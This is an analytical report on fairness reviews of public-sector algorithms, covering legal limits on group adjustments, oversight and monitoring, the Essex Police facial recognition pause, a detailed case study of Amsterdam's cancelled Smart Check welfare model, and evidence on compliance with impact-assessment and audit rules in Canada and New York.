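### Adjusting a model by group

Giving each group its own cut-off would close the gap most directly, but it is also the fix most likely to be unlawful.

Weerts and colleagues compare separate cut-offs to quotas, which the EU's Court of Justice allows only within narrow limits. In *Kalanke*, the court rejected a policy that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man. In *Marschall*, it accepted a similar policy because an individual man's circumstances could still tip the decision his way. Weerts and colleagues conclude that separate cut-offs would probably be lawful only as a tie-breaker between people with nearly equal scores, and only with a real review of each person's circumstances.

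They also argue that many corrections are not preferential treatment. If past inspectors searched migrants' files more thoroughly than others', correcting the labels removes an error from the data. Training the model on more examples from a group it handles badly can make it more accurate for that group without harming anyone else, though it can distort the scores if base rates differ. The dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute said this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze had a duty to act. The ruling is encouraging, but it comes from one national body, and there is little case law.

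The United States is stricter. Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law, bars employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (quoted by Mondaq). The Office of Legal Counsel goes further, arguing that a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer could be breaking the law by dropping a variable solely to even out its hiring rates. It would be safer to have a reason that doesn't depend on the group figures, such as that the variable barely improves predictions, and to make the change before scoring real applicants. Government bodies that use race in a decision also face strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test.

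EU employment law requires reasonable accommodation for disabled people, so an employer may have to offer a deaf applicant another way to take a test.

### Who makes the decision

A fixed limit is quick to apply and hard to dispute after a disappointing result, but it can be badly chosen. British police guidance suggests that about one false alert per 1,000 faces is acceptable for live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. A van that scanned 40,000 faces in a day could stay within this limit while wrongly alerting officers to 40 people, even if all 40 were Black.

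A reasoned judgement can take account of such things, but people under pressure can reason their way to the result they want. When police chiefs weighed bias against the number of leads, the complaints came from the forces that wanted the leads, and the people the software might wrongly flag had no say.

Sign-off by someone outside the project helps if that person isn't responsible for its deadlines or savings. Canada requires a more senior official to approve systems with a higher impact level, but that official still works for the department that wants the system. A veto gives the most protection, but an unelected panel of claimants could use it to block a useful system.

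The welfare office could combine these rules. If the gap is within the limit, a senior official outside the project may approve the model with written reasons. If it exceeds the limit, or the claimants' panel objects, the city council's welfare committee must vote in public before launch. Weakening a safeguard later should require the same approval as launching the model. Under such a rule, the police could not have reversed the higher threshold so easily after forces complained.

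### Checks after launch

The office can count most false positives because caseworkers examine every application the model flags. To find what the model misses, they also need to examine some applications it did not flag. A random sample of 50 a month would reveal about 42 missed overpayments a year at the rates above. That is too few to compare groups but enough to notice a large decline. Caseworkers should review these files without stopping anyone's payments.

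The trigger for a new review should allow for chance. With the revised model, the office would expect to wrongly check about 64 honest migrants in an average quarter. Chance alone would usually produce between 49 and 79, so 80 is a sensible trigger. If the number of migrant applicants changes, the office should recalculate the trigger.

CSIRO recommends collecting demographic data for this monitoring, watching for new groups of users, and checking whether the benefits reach different groups fairly. The office should therefore also count successful appeals, complaints, and applications that people abandon after receiving a letter. The earlier triggers for a review, such as a new version of the model, still apply if none of these counts has changed.

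Monitoring achieves little if nobody acts on it. Dutch probation services used a risk tool called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to advise judges and prosecutors, according to NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). In 2020, researchers warned the justice ministry about the tool's use of postcodes (DutchNews.nl, 2026). In February 2026, the justice inspectorate found that the tool relied on outdated data from a different population. The tool also used neighbourhood and income without the justification that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had called for, according to Privacy-Web's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*. The probation services paused it only after the inspectorate's findings, according to an official briefing published by Officiële Bekendmakingen.

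The welfare office should name someone outside the project who can switch off the model the same day, and make sure caseworkers can still choose applications without it. After a suspension, the office also needs to find people whom earlier mistakes may have harmed. In the Dutch case, the probation service thought it unlikely that some people had received longer sentences because of OxRec, but could not rule it out.

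### How Essex Police paused and changed its cameras

Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024, with an alert threshold of 55 out of 100. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the officer who authorises the deployments, reports that the software had scanned 2.59 million faces and produced four false alerts by the time its use was paused.

The first false alert, in October 2024, came from a thumbnail-sized watchlist photo. The supplier, Corsight, changed the software to reject such images. In August 2025, the force had three more false alerts in nine days. One came from another low-quality image that the software should have rejected, so the first fix had failed. Another scored 55.19, barely over the threshold. The last came from a good-quality photo of a missing child in profile. It scored 75.46, so a modest rise in the threshold would not have prevented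 it. The force paused deployments that day, 26 August, and later raised the minimum face sizes for both camera and watchlist images.

The force had also commissioned a bias study from the University of Cambridge, in which 188 actors walked past the cameras. The software identified about half of those on the watchlist. Its rate of correct identification was about ten percentage points higher for Black participants than for white ones. A police spokesperson later gave potential bias as the reason for the pause, while Jennings mentions both the false alerts and the study.

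In a second test, by the National Physical Laboratory, the software correctly identified 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The difference was not statistically significant, and the laboratory rated the software equitable at the force's threshold of 55, which the force kept. But both tests found a gap in the same direction, which deserves more weight than Jennings gives it. At the same threshold, police are more likely to catch a wanted man if he is Black and less likely to find a missing man if he is white.

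Jennings also reports no disparity in incorrect identifications at that threshold. But Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people the software misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the participants. If misidentification were unrelated to race, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the assessment should have discussed them.

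Deployments resumed in April 2026. By the summer, according to a company announcement, the cameras had scanned another 353,000 faces and led to 57 arrests with no false matches. This is weak evidence that the changes worked, because the old rate would have produced only about half a false alert on average in that many scans. The force now plans to review alerts and outcomes by age, gender and ethnicity every quarter, which is an improvement, but it has not said in the assessment how many false alerts would trigger another pause.

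### What to publish

The public learned of the Essex pause almost seven months later, from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. Campaigners had obtained an earlier equality assessment through a freedom of information request. Experts criticised it for relying on tests of other suppliers' algorithms, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. They could spot this only because they had both the assessment and the test reports. Police chiefs had known for more than a year about bias in the facial recognition technology used with the Police National Database, but nobody had told even the ICO, which expressed its disappointment in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

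To contest a decision to use a system, an outsider needs the test details the office would ask a supplier for, the results for the existing process, the options the organisation rejected, and the approver's reasons. An office can reasonably withhold the exact scoring rules if they would help people cheat, but that reason doesn't apply to error rates by group.

People the model has picked out also need to know that it did so, which facts mattered most, and who can reverse the result. Dutch probation officers include OxRec's results in a report to the client, the prosecutor and the judge, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register. Clients can then dispute their own answers, but they would have needed the inspectorate's findings to argue that the tool was unsuitable for everyone.

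### A model decision record

The welfare office could publish its decision on one page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Application-checking model, version 2.1, set to select 2,000 applications a year |
| Decision | 12 April: use for 12 months, on the conditions below |
| Aim | Find overpayments of more than £50 a month |
| Problems found | Version 2.0 wrongly selected 12.0% of honest migrants and 6.0% of other honest applicants. Two of five blind testers could not upload documents. |
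| Changes | We removed number of past addresses. In a retest with 1,000 honest people per group, the rates were 8.5% and 6.8%. The gap is 1.7 points (95% interval: −0.6 to 4.0), and our limit is 5. |
| Options rejected | Caseworkers' choice: 135 more honest people checked a year. Random choice: 525 more. Separate cut-offs: unequal treatment of people with the same score. |
| Remaining gap | About 51 extra honest migrants checked a year. We accept this because both groups face fewer checks than now, and no alternative we tested did better for both. |
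| Conditions | Payments continue during checks, at a cost of about £400,000 a year. Applicants may send documents by post or bring them to the counter. |
| Still unknown | Error rates for people with rare disabilities. R. Shah will read every wrong decision about them and report by 1 September. |
| Objection | The claimants' panel wants random checks only. Our written reply is attached. |
| Approver | The city council's welfare committee, by 7 votes to 4 |
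| Monitoring | Quarterly results by group, plus 50 unflagged applications a month. A new review starts if we wrongly check 80 migrants in a quarter. |
| Power to suspend | The head of internal audit, on the same day. Caseworkers then choose the applications. |
| Next review | 12 October, or before any new version |
| How to object | Write to the committee clerk about this decision, or to the appeals officer about your own case |

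## Amsterdam's welfare model: a full review from first test to cancellation

The welfare office in these examples is invented, but Amsterdam spent about four years on a model much like the one that office wants. The city tested its model for bias, corrected it, consulted welfare recipients and ran a pilot, then cancelled the project. It also gave journalists enough access to check much of this work, so the case is unusually well documented.

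### What the city wanted and what it built

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may pass it to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. The investigation can delay the payment. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

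In 2019 Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and have a larger share of them find a real problem. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the money. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

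The most detailed technical account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. For its Smart Check model, the city chose an explainable boosting machine, which makes it easier for staff to see how each variable affects a score. Smart Check used 15 variables, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

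The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using the outcomes as labels. The city admitted that staff had applied the label "investigation-worthy" subjectively, so the model could learn their biases. The files also covered only people whom someone had already decided to investigate, who may differ from ordinary applicants.

### Approval from advisers, refusal from welfare recipients

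The city carried out a data protection impact assessment and a human rights assessment. According to the Pulitzer Center, it also consulted its data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. The commission is an external, independent adviser. *De Commissie Persoonsgegevens Amsterdam* (Janssen, 2025) dates the commission's advice on the model to May 2023. The city says the pilot started in April, so the advice came too late to influence the decision to begin.

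The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, first saw the plan in late 2021, two years after design work began. In March 2022, after two more meetings, it asked the city to stop. openresearch.amsterdam, which hosts the city's account of the project, lists three objections:

- Variables such as year of birth were discriminatory.
- Processing everyone's personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.
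- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

The developers removed age and some other variables, and took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. The council had asked them to end the project, but they continued with the improved version, and the council took no further part. Elected city councillors heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker of the Green Party, said they were informed rather than asked to vote.

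### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city had to pick one measure of fairness, and it chose the false positive share, which is the share of everyone in a group who are wrongly flagged. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation was the main harm, so the same share of each group should face one. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it mostly measured the efficiency of the model's predictions.

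The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because a reviewer needs to know only which flags were wrong and how many people are in the group. The false positive rate also requires knowing which unflagged people were honest, and Amsterdam had to rely on its caseworkers' judgement for that.

### The first model's results

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on real applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later obtained counts for the first model, and calculated these figures by nationality:

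| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

The base rates follow from the last two rows. The false positive share is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by the whole group, and the false positive rate is the same number divided by the people who did not need checking. Dividing the share by the rate therefore gives the proportion of the group who did not need checking. For non-Dutch people this is 17.68 ÷ 43.88, or 40%, so the base rate is about 60%. For Dutch people it is 13.70 ÷ 25.86, or 53%, so the base rate is about 47%.

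Out of 1,000 non-Dutch people, about 597 needed checking. The model flagged 354 of them, along with 177 of the 403 who didn't need it. Out of 1,000 Dutch people, 470 needed checking. The model flagged 209 of them, along with 137 of the other 530.

Non-Dutch people have the lower false discovery rate because their base rate is higher, so a larger share of their flags is correct. The same was true of group B in the earlier invented test. But an honest applicant has no reason to care how many other people the model flagged correctly. Their own chance of being flagged was 44% if they were non-Dutch and 26% if they were Dutch.

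The city's measure, the false positive share, made this gap look smaller than it was. Non-Dutch people did 29% worse than Dutch people on that measure, but 70% worse on the false positive rate. Even if the model had achieved a perfect result on the city's measure by wrongly flagging 15% of everyone in each group, the false positive rate would have been 37% for non-Dutch people and 28% for Dutch people. An office that worries about investigating honest people should look at both measures, even if it has less confidence in the data behind the false positive rate.

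These base rates are close to those in the training data, where more than half of the cases were positive, but caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. The 44% and 26% rates of wrong flags are useful for comparing the two groups, but they are not the chances an ordinary applicant would have faced. The base rates also depend on the city's labels, so part of the difference between 60% and 47% could come from how staff judged the two groups.

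The model did worse on other comparisons. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do, and found the opposite pattern. Caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people.

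### Reweighting the training data

The team knew the city would cancel the project unless the team could correct the bias. It tried reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others when the model learns. Among people labelled worth investigating, the team gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for everyone else in the data.

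Suppose the files contain 100 people from each group, and investigators found problems with 40 of the Western people and 60 of the non-Western people. The team could give each of the 40 a weight of 1.25 and each of the 60 a weight of 0.83, so that both sets count as about 50 people. It would adjust the weights of the problem-free cases to match. In the weighted data, half of each group has a problem, so using a variable as a stand-in for nationality does not improve the model's predictions.

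The correction worked on the old applications. Western and non-Western people now had almost the same false positive share, and so did Dutch and non-Dutch people. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality, and men were still more likely than women to be flagged by mistake. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch people also grew substantially, as expected from the proofs about conflicting measures.

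The first model had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children, and reweighting widened the gap. The city did not know this because its bias analysis never compared people with and without children. Lighthouse Reports found the gap later by asking the city to run the comparison, so the city evidently had the data.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of a similar problem in a letter to officials. He argued that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

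### The pilot

The city began using Smart Check on live applications in 2023. The city dates the pilot from April to August, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. The difference may be due to an early phase with a limited set of applicants, in which a caseworker reviewed the same applications as the model. From June, the model screened every new application.

In *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, Çapkurt (2025) describes the procedure using the city's final evaluation. She is a legal scholar and a vice-chair of the personal data commission that advised on the model. The application form included a notice about Smart Check and a way to opt out, which nobody used. That is weak evidence of consent, because someone who needs the money may worry that opting out looks suspicious. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408. Staff then used a six-question checklist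 to decide whether to pass each flagged application to an investigator, so not every flag led to an investigation.

The model flagged 408 applications, or 26%. Caseworkers usually flagged about 7%, which would have been around 110 applications, although the two rates may not cover the same stage or kind of case. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations and hardly changed how often they uncovered a problem.

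The bias had also changed direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

The city read the pilot differently. Its final evaluation, according to openresearch.amsterdam, found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Once the model had fully replaced the first screening, caseworkers no longer screened any current applications in the old way, so any comparison had to use older data. Neither side has good evidence that the model was better or worse than a caseworker in the summer of 2023.

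The journalists reported a gap between women and men, while the city reported that it could not tell whether the model discriminated. These findings could both be correct, because the pilot was small. Suppose half of the 1,582 applicants were women and 245 of the 408 flags were wrong. A 22% gap would then mean that about 135 women and 110 men were wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that big about 8% of the time.

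### Possible causes

Nobody has established why the results changed. The most likely explanation for the extra flags is the mix of cases in the training data. If exactly half of those cases were positive, a score at the cut-off of 0.56 meant odds of about 1.27 to 1 that an application needed checking. If only 7% of live applications need checking, the starting odds fall from 1 to 1 to 0.075 to 1, and the same score means odds of about 0.096 to 1 (0.075 × 1.27), or a probability of about 9%. On these assumptions, a cut-off that seemed to mean "more likely than not" would have flagged people with only a 9% chance of having a problem. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

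A higher cut-off would not obviously have fixed the reversed gaps. They have several possible explanations, and more than one may be true:

- **Overcorrection.** The team set the weights using old investigations. If nationality and errors were less closely linked among applicants in 2023, the correction would have pushed too far and moved wrong flags onto Dutch people.
- **Different judges.** Whether a flag counts as wrong depends on the person who checks it. The pilot's gaps ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' earlier ones. If the staff who checked flags in the pilot used a different standard from the experts in 2022, the measured bias could have changed even if the model's behaviour had not.
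- **Different applicants.** More than a year separated the last test applications from the pilot, and the training files contained only people under suspicion. The model may have met combinations of circumstances that it had rarely seen.
- **Chance.** With this few wrong flags, some of the reversal could be noise.

A reviewer facing the same puzzle could also run the original model on the pilot applications. If it shows no bias against migrants there either, the applicants or the judges have probably changed. Re-checking a sample of flags with nationality hidden could then help show which.

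### The cancellation

In early November 2023, de Zwart formally advised the city to stop. He argued that the model carried an inevitable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. Councillors asked for a technical briefing on the evaluation and agreed with his decision in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

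Groot Wassink's stated reason was that the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever do this, and that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to minimise it. She is right to reject that standard, which would also require the city to stop using caseworkers. If the city had agreed a limit on the gap before the pilot, the team would have known how many applications it needed and the alderman would have had a threshold to apply. Stopping was still reasonable, because the city was imposing a risk on people who needed the money without solid evidence of an offsetting benefit.

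### What the public register said

Amsterdam published details of Smart Check in the national register of government algorithms, which is more than many cities do. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the impact assessments, the types of data and the steps at which staff intervene. It also makes three claims, which the pilot did not bear out or left in dispute:

| Claim in the register | Pilot result |
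|---|---|
| The model treats groups more equally than the current process on almost all sensitive characteristics | Gaps by sex and nationality, in the opposite direction from the first test; the city called its analysis inconclusive |
| The model is better than staff at judging which applications to investigate | Better, according to the city; hardly any different, according to Lighthouse Reports |
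| Unnecessary investigations become less common | Fewer false positives, according to the city; more investigations, according to Lighthouse Reports |

The first claim was a reasonable description of the reweighted model's results on old applications, at least for the characteristics the city had tested. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, two years after the pilot, but the claims remain in the present tense. The entry marks the model as out of use and gives no results from the pilot. An official in another city reading the entry might conclude that Amsterdam had built a fairer system and dropped it for some unrelated reason.

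### Limits of the journalists' data

European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records. As Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains, the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. This method protected the applicants' privacy, and other auditors could use it too, but the journalists had to trust the city's numbers. They saw no sign of tampering, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports.

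However, the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It failed to recreate the original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the overall pattern was the same.

The totals covered sex, three age cut-offs, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood, one at a time. They cannot show whether the model was unfair to migrant women or young fathers, so de Zwart's warning about intersectional groups remains untested. The totals also did not cover disability.

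### What the review caught, and when

| Problem | How it came to light | What might have found it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory variables, such as age | The Participation Council objected in 2022 | A check of every variable before the first meeting |
| Wrong flags for migrants and men | The city's test on old applications in 2022 | Little; the test did its job before the model affected anyone |
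| Caseworkers' own bias | The same test | An audit of the existing process before the city chose a model |
| Wrong flags for parents | Journalists' tests, published in 2025 | One more comparison in 2022, with data the city held |
| Too many flags | The pilot | A silent test on current applications |
| Reversed gaps by sex and nationality | The pilot | A longer silent test, with staff checking a random sample |
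| Whether screening everyone is proportionate | The council raised it in 2022; no bias test could settle it | A public vote before development |

The 2022 test was valuable because without it, the city would have used a model that was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western passports. Counting flags in a silent test requires no investigations, so the city could have discovered the excess within weeks and without involving applicants. The reversed gaps would have been harder to find because staff would have had to check many files, and a sample the size of the pilot might have been as inconclusive as the pilot was.

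Equal error rates would not answer the council's question about proportionality. The council's figure of 3% roughly fits the city's own numbers, since caseworkers flagged about 7% of people and fewer than half of the investigations found anything. If that figure is right, the city was scoring 100 people to find three. To inform the debate over whether that is acceptable, the city could have counted how many honest applicants an investigation left without money, and for how long, but its bias tests compared only who was wrongly flagged. The tests also did not cover a harm raised by Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients in Amsterdam. He said officials could hide behind the system, which would make mistakes harder to correct.

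### What each side concluded

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, did not think the results justified giving up, and would have liked about 12 more months to test and refine the model. He also doubted that the Participation Council would ever have accepted it, because its members feared another scandal like the childcare benefits affair, in which the Dutch national government, with the help of an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud.

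Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who worked on the project, says the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. He thinks it may have been a mistake to start with such a complicated system.

De Zwart argues that the city used every recommended tool on an idea that was bad from the start, because officials should not judge people by statistical patterns in others' past behaviour. He asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare and haven't applied. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, would rather the city had dealt with benefits that lag behind the cost of living. IJmker thinks the money might have paid for more staff to talk to people in person.

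The critics' case against the model is strong, but Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that much of it also applies to the caseworkers. The city's own test found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often, and cancelling the model put caseworkers back in charge of the first screening. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council had always said so. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

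## Whether required reviews are carried out

Amsterdam's review was unusually thorough. Most of the evidence from elsewhere concerns whether organisations carry out required reviews at all. Canada has one of the longest records because its federal government has required assessments since 2019 and expects departments to publish them.

### How many assessments Canada has published

Very few assessments were completed at first. An early report, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, cites the Globe and Mail's finding that only one had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. The newspaper also found that the Department of National Defence had failed to do one. By 2021 only two tools had been through the process, according to The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust*. The directive then covered only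 tools that went into use after April 2020, which partly explains the low number.

The public register of assessments had 18 entries in April 2024, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. It had 22 that August, according to Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, an article for the non-profit World Privacy Forum. Nearly half of them came from one department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada.

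The government was using far more tools than that. Researchers had listed 303 of its AI applications, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 4% of the 303, or about 12, had a public assessment.

The compliance rate can't be calculated without knowing how many of the 303 tools needed an assessment. Many may play no part in administrative decisions and so fall outside the directive, which would put compliance above 4%. The 12 assessments would mean 40% compliance if 30 tools needed one, but 8% if 150 did.

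The government's first AI register, published in November 2025, could have supplied that number. Das and colleagues analysed all 409 systems in it, using an existing framework for studying algorithms in public bodies. One researcher coded the entries, and the other three helped refine the codes. They noticed a "limited presence" of completed assessments but did not count them.

The entries make it hard to tell which systems need an assessment. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, but a tool that only staff use may still affect the public. The border agency's SSAName3, for example, flags high-risk travellers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal data. Its entry gives almost no information about how officers review the flags.

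The register is also incomplete. It covers 42 of more than 200 federal bodies. Chinook, a tool used on visa and permit applications, is not listed by that name, although it may appear under another. The OECD describes the register as an early version assembled from existing sources, including published assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. A system that a department neither assessed nor disclosed is therefore less likely to be listed, so even a full count of the register would probably overstate the share of government systems that have an assessment.

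A simple improvement would be to link each register entry to its assessment, as Scassa suggested in *Canada's proposed AI Register* before the register came out. An entry without a link would show that the assessment was missing or that the department thought it did not need one.

### Gender analyses, peer reviews and launch dates

A published questionnaire contains only part of a fairness review. More of the evidence should be in the GBA Plus and the peer review, which are harder to find.

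William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, told Kaye that he had never expected to see a GBA Plus for an immigration system. He and other lawyers had requested such documents before, mostly without success. Then the immigration department published one for a tool that sorts applications to a youth work programme, and Tao called the disclosure "unheard of". The document helped the lawyers discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the department categorises applicants. A fairness reviewer would want to check all three as possible proxies. Kaye gives no total for published GBA Plus documents, but Tao's surprise suggests there were very few in early 2024.

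Part of the problem with peer reviews was the directive itself. The government's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that the directive did not specify when a peer review should happen and did not require departments to release any information about it once it was complete. It was also unclear when departments had to release the assessment. Since April 2023, they have had to publish the assessment and any required peer review findings before launch, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

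Neither Kaye nor Das and colleagues report how many assessments were published before their systems launched. Readers can compare a particular system's start date with the publication date of its assessment. This comparison is imperfect because a department may finish an assessment months before posting it, or post one that it completed after all the important decisions had been made.

### New York City's hiring audits

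New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits rather than impact assessments. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city must have had an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, separately and combined. The employer must post a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The employer does not have to consult anyone or stop using a tool that does badly in the audit.

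The law's record is still relevant to impact assessments, which are harder to check than posted audits. An inspector can check for a posted audit by looking on a website, but judging an impact assessment requires reading it and knowing something about the system. If employers ignore the duty that is easier to check, a regulator should not expect good impact assessments without supervision.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 of them (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). As in Canada, these are not compliance rates, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human. An employer can post nothing if it decides that its recruiters have the final say. Wright and colleagues coined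 the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether such an employer is exempt or breaking the law.

Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The tools may have treated groups that evenly. But an employer with a worse result has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it, so the published audits are probably skewed toward good results.

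The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Few rejected applicants know that software scored them, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers are complying.

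An audit office can also account for unpublished documents by asking public bodies directly. The Netherlands Court of Audit did this in 2024 and found that Dutch government organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of their AI systems. This figure is more informative than Canada's 4% because it is a share of known systems and includes unpublished work. However, it covers risk assessments in general, some of which may not have compared groups.

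### What practitioners report

Surveys reach private companies that publish nothing. For *Diversity and Inclusion in AI*, CSIRO researchers surveyed 61 people who build, manage or govern AI systems, between October and December 2024. Of these, 87% thought that diverse and inclusive data reduce bias, but far fewer worked in organisations that check for it:

| Practice in the respondent's organisation | Share reporting it |
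|---|---|
| Balancing, reweighting or otherwise preparing data to reduce bias | 67% |
| Auditing datasets for bias | 41% |
| Testing algorithms for bias | 39% |
| External reviews of how inclusive a system is | 23% |
| Regular audits of how inclusive a system is | 21% |
| Fully implemented policies on diversity and inclusion in AI | 18% |

More organisations try to correct bias than test for it. A team that reweights its data without testing the result cannot know whether the correction worked, and Amsterdam's experience shows that a correction that works on old cases can fail badly on new ones. Attention also drops after launch. While 59% of respondents said their organisations considered diversity and inclusion before and during development, only 41% said they did so afterwards.

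The respondents cited a lack of clear guidelines (54%) and inconsistent enforcement across teams (41%) as obstacles more often than resistance from stakeholders (13%). Nearly half (49%) also said they lacked complete and accurate demographic data. Anonymising data can make this problem worse, and 62% said their organisations did so.

These percentages are rough. The researchers recruited through professional networks, mailing lists and social media, so people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. Even with a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 41% figure on bias audits of datasets would be about 29% to 53%. About half of the respondents had five years' experience or less, and 30% did not know how their organisation evaluated inclusiveness. The survey also asked about an organisation's usual practices, so a company that audits one dataset in twenty could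 count as one that does audits.

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues describe conducting 107 assessments at one large online company, with the staff who build its personalisation, recommendation and subscription systems. That is almost five times as many as the Canadian government had published by August 2024. Ashar and colleagues warn that the lack of industry-wide standards could make such assessments less useful, since one company's may involve very different work from another's.

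### Late and minimal reviews in other fields

Governments have assessed the effects of new policies for decades, so there is a longer record of what officials do when they have to write impact assessments than there is for AI. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments* reviews research on five kinds of assessment, mainly in Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Sweden and Wales.

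| Kind of assessment | Place and period | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | UK, 2002–2004 | Compliance between 92% and 100% |
| Regulatory | Ireland, 2011–2015 | Assessments for nearly half of more than 200 bills |
| Regulatory | Sweden, mid-2000s | Almost 10,000 in five years, most of them only a few sentences long |
| Gender | Netherlands, 1994–2004 | At least 22 policies assessed, out of hundreds developed each year |
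| Health | Review published in 2007 | Only half of 54 assessments reported to decision-makers |

The Swedish figures suggest that a scheme should not be judged by how many forms it produces. Compliance was high in Britain, but a study of British assessments from 2005 to 2007 found that they often lacked a systematic analysis of alternatives, as if officials had begun them after choosing an option. A department would be doing the same with an AI system if it signed a contract before filling in the section on whether it needed AI.

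Officials can also carry out reviews but choose the wrong policies to assess. Ireland required "poverty proofing", an analysis of how policies would affect poor people. Formal compliance was high, but departments seemed to apply it mainly to policies already meant to reduce poverty, where they expected favourable results. Some reports just asserted that the effect on poor people would be positive. An organisation could do the same with AI by carefully reviewing a translation tool for migrants and skipping the fraud model that selects migrants for investigation.

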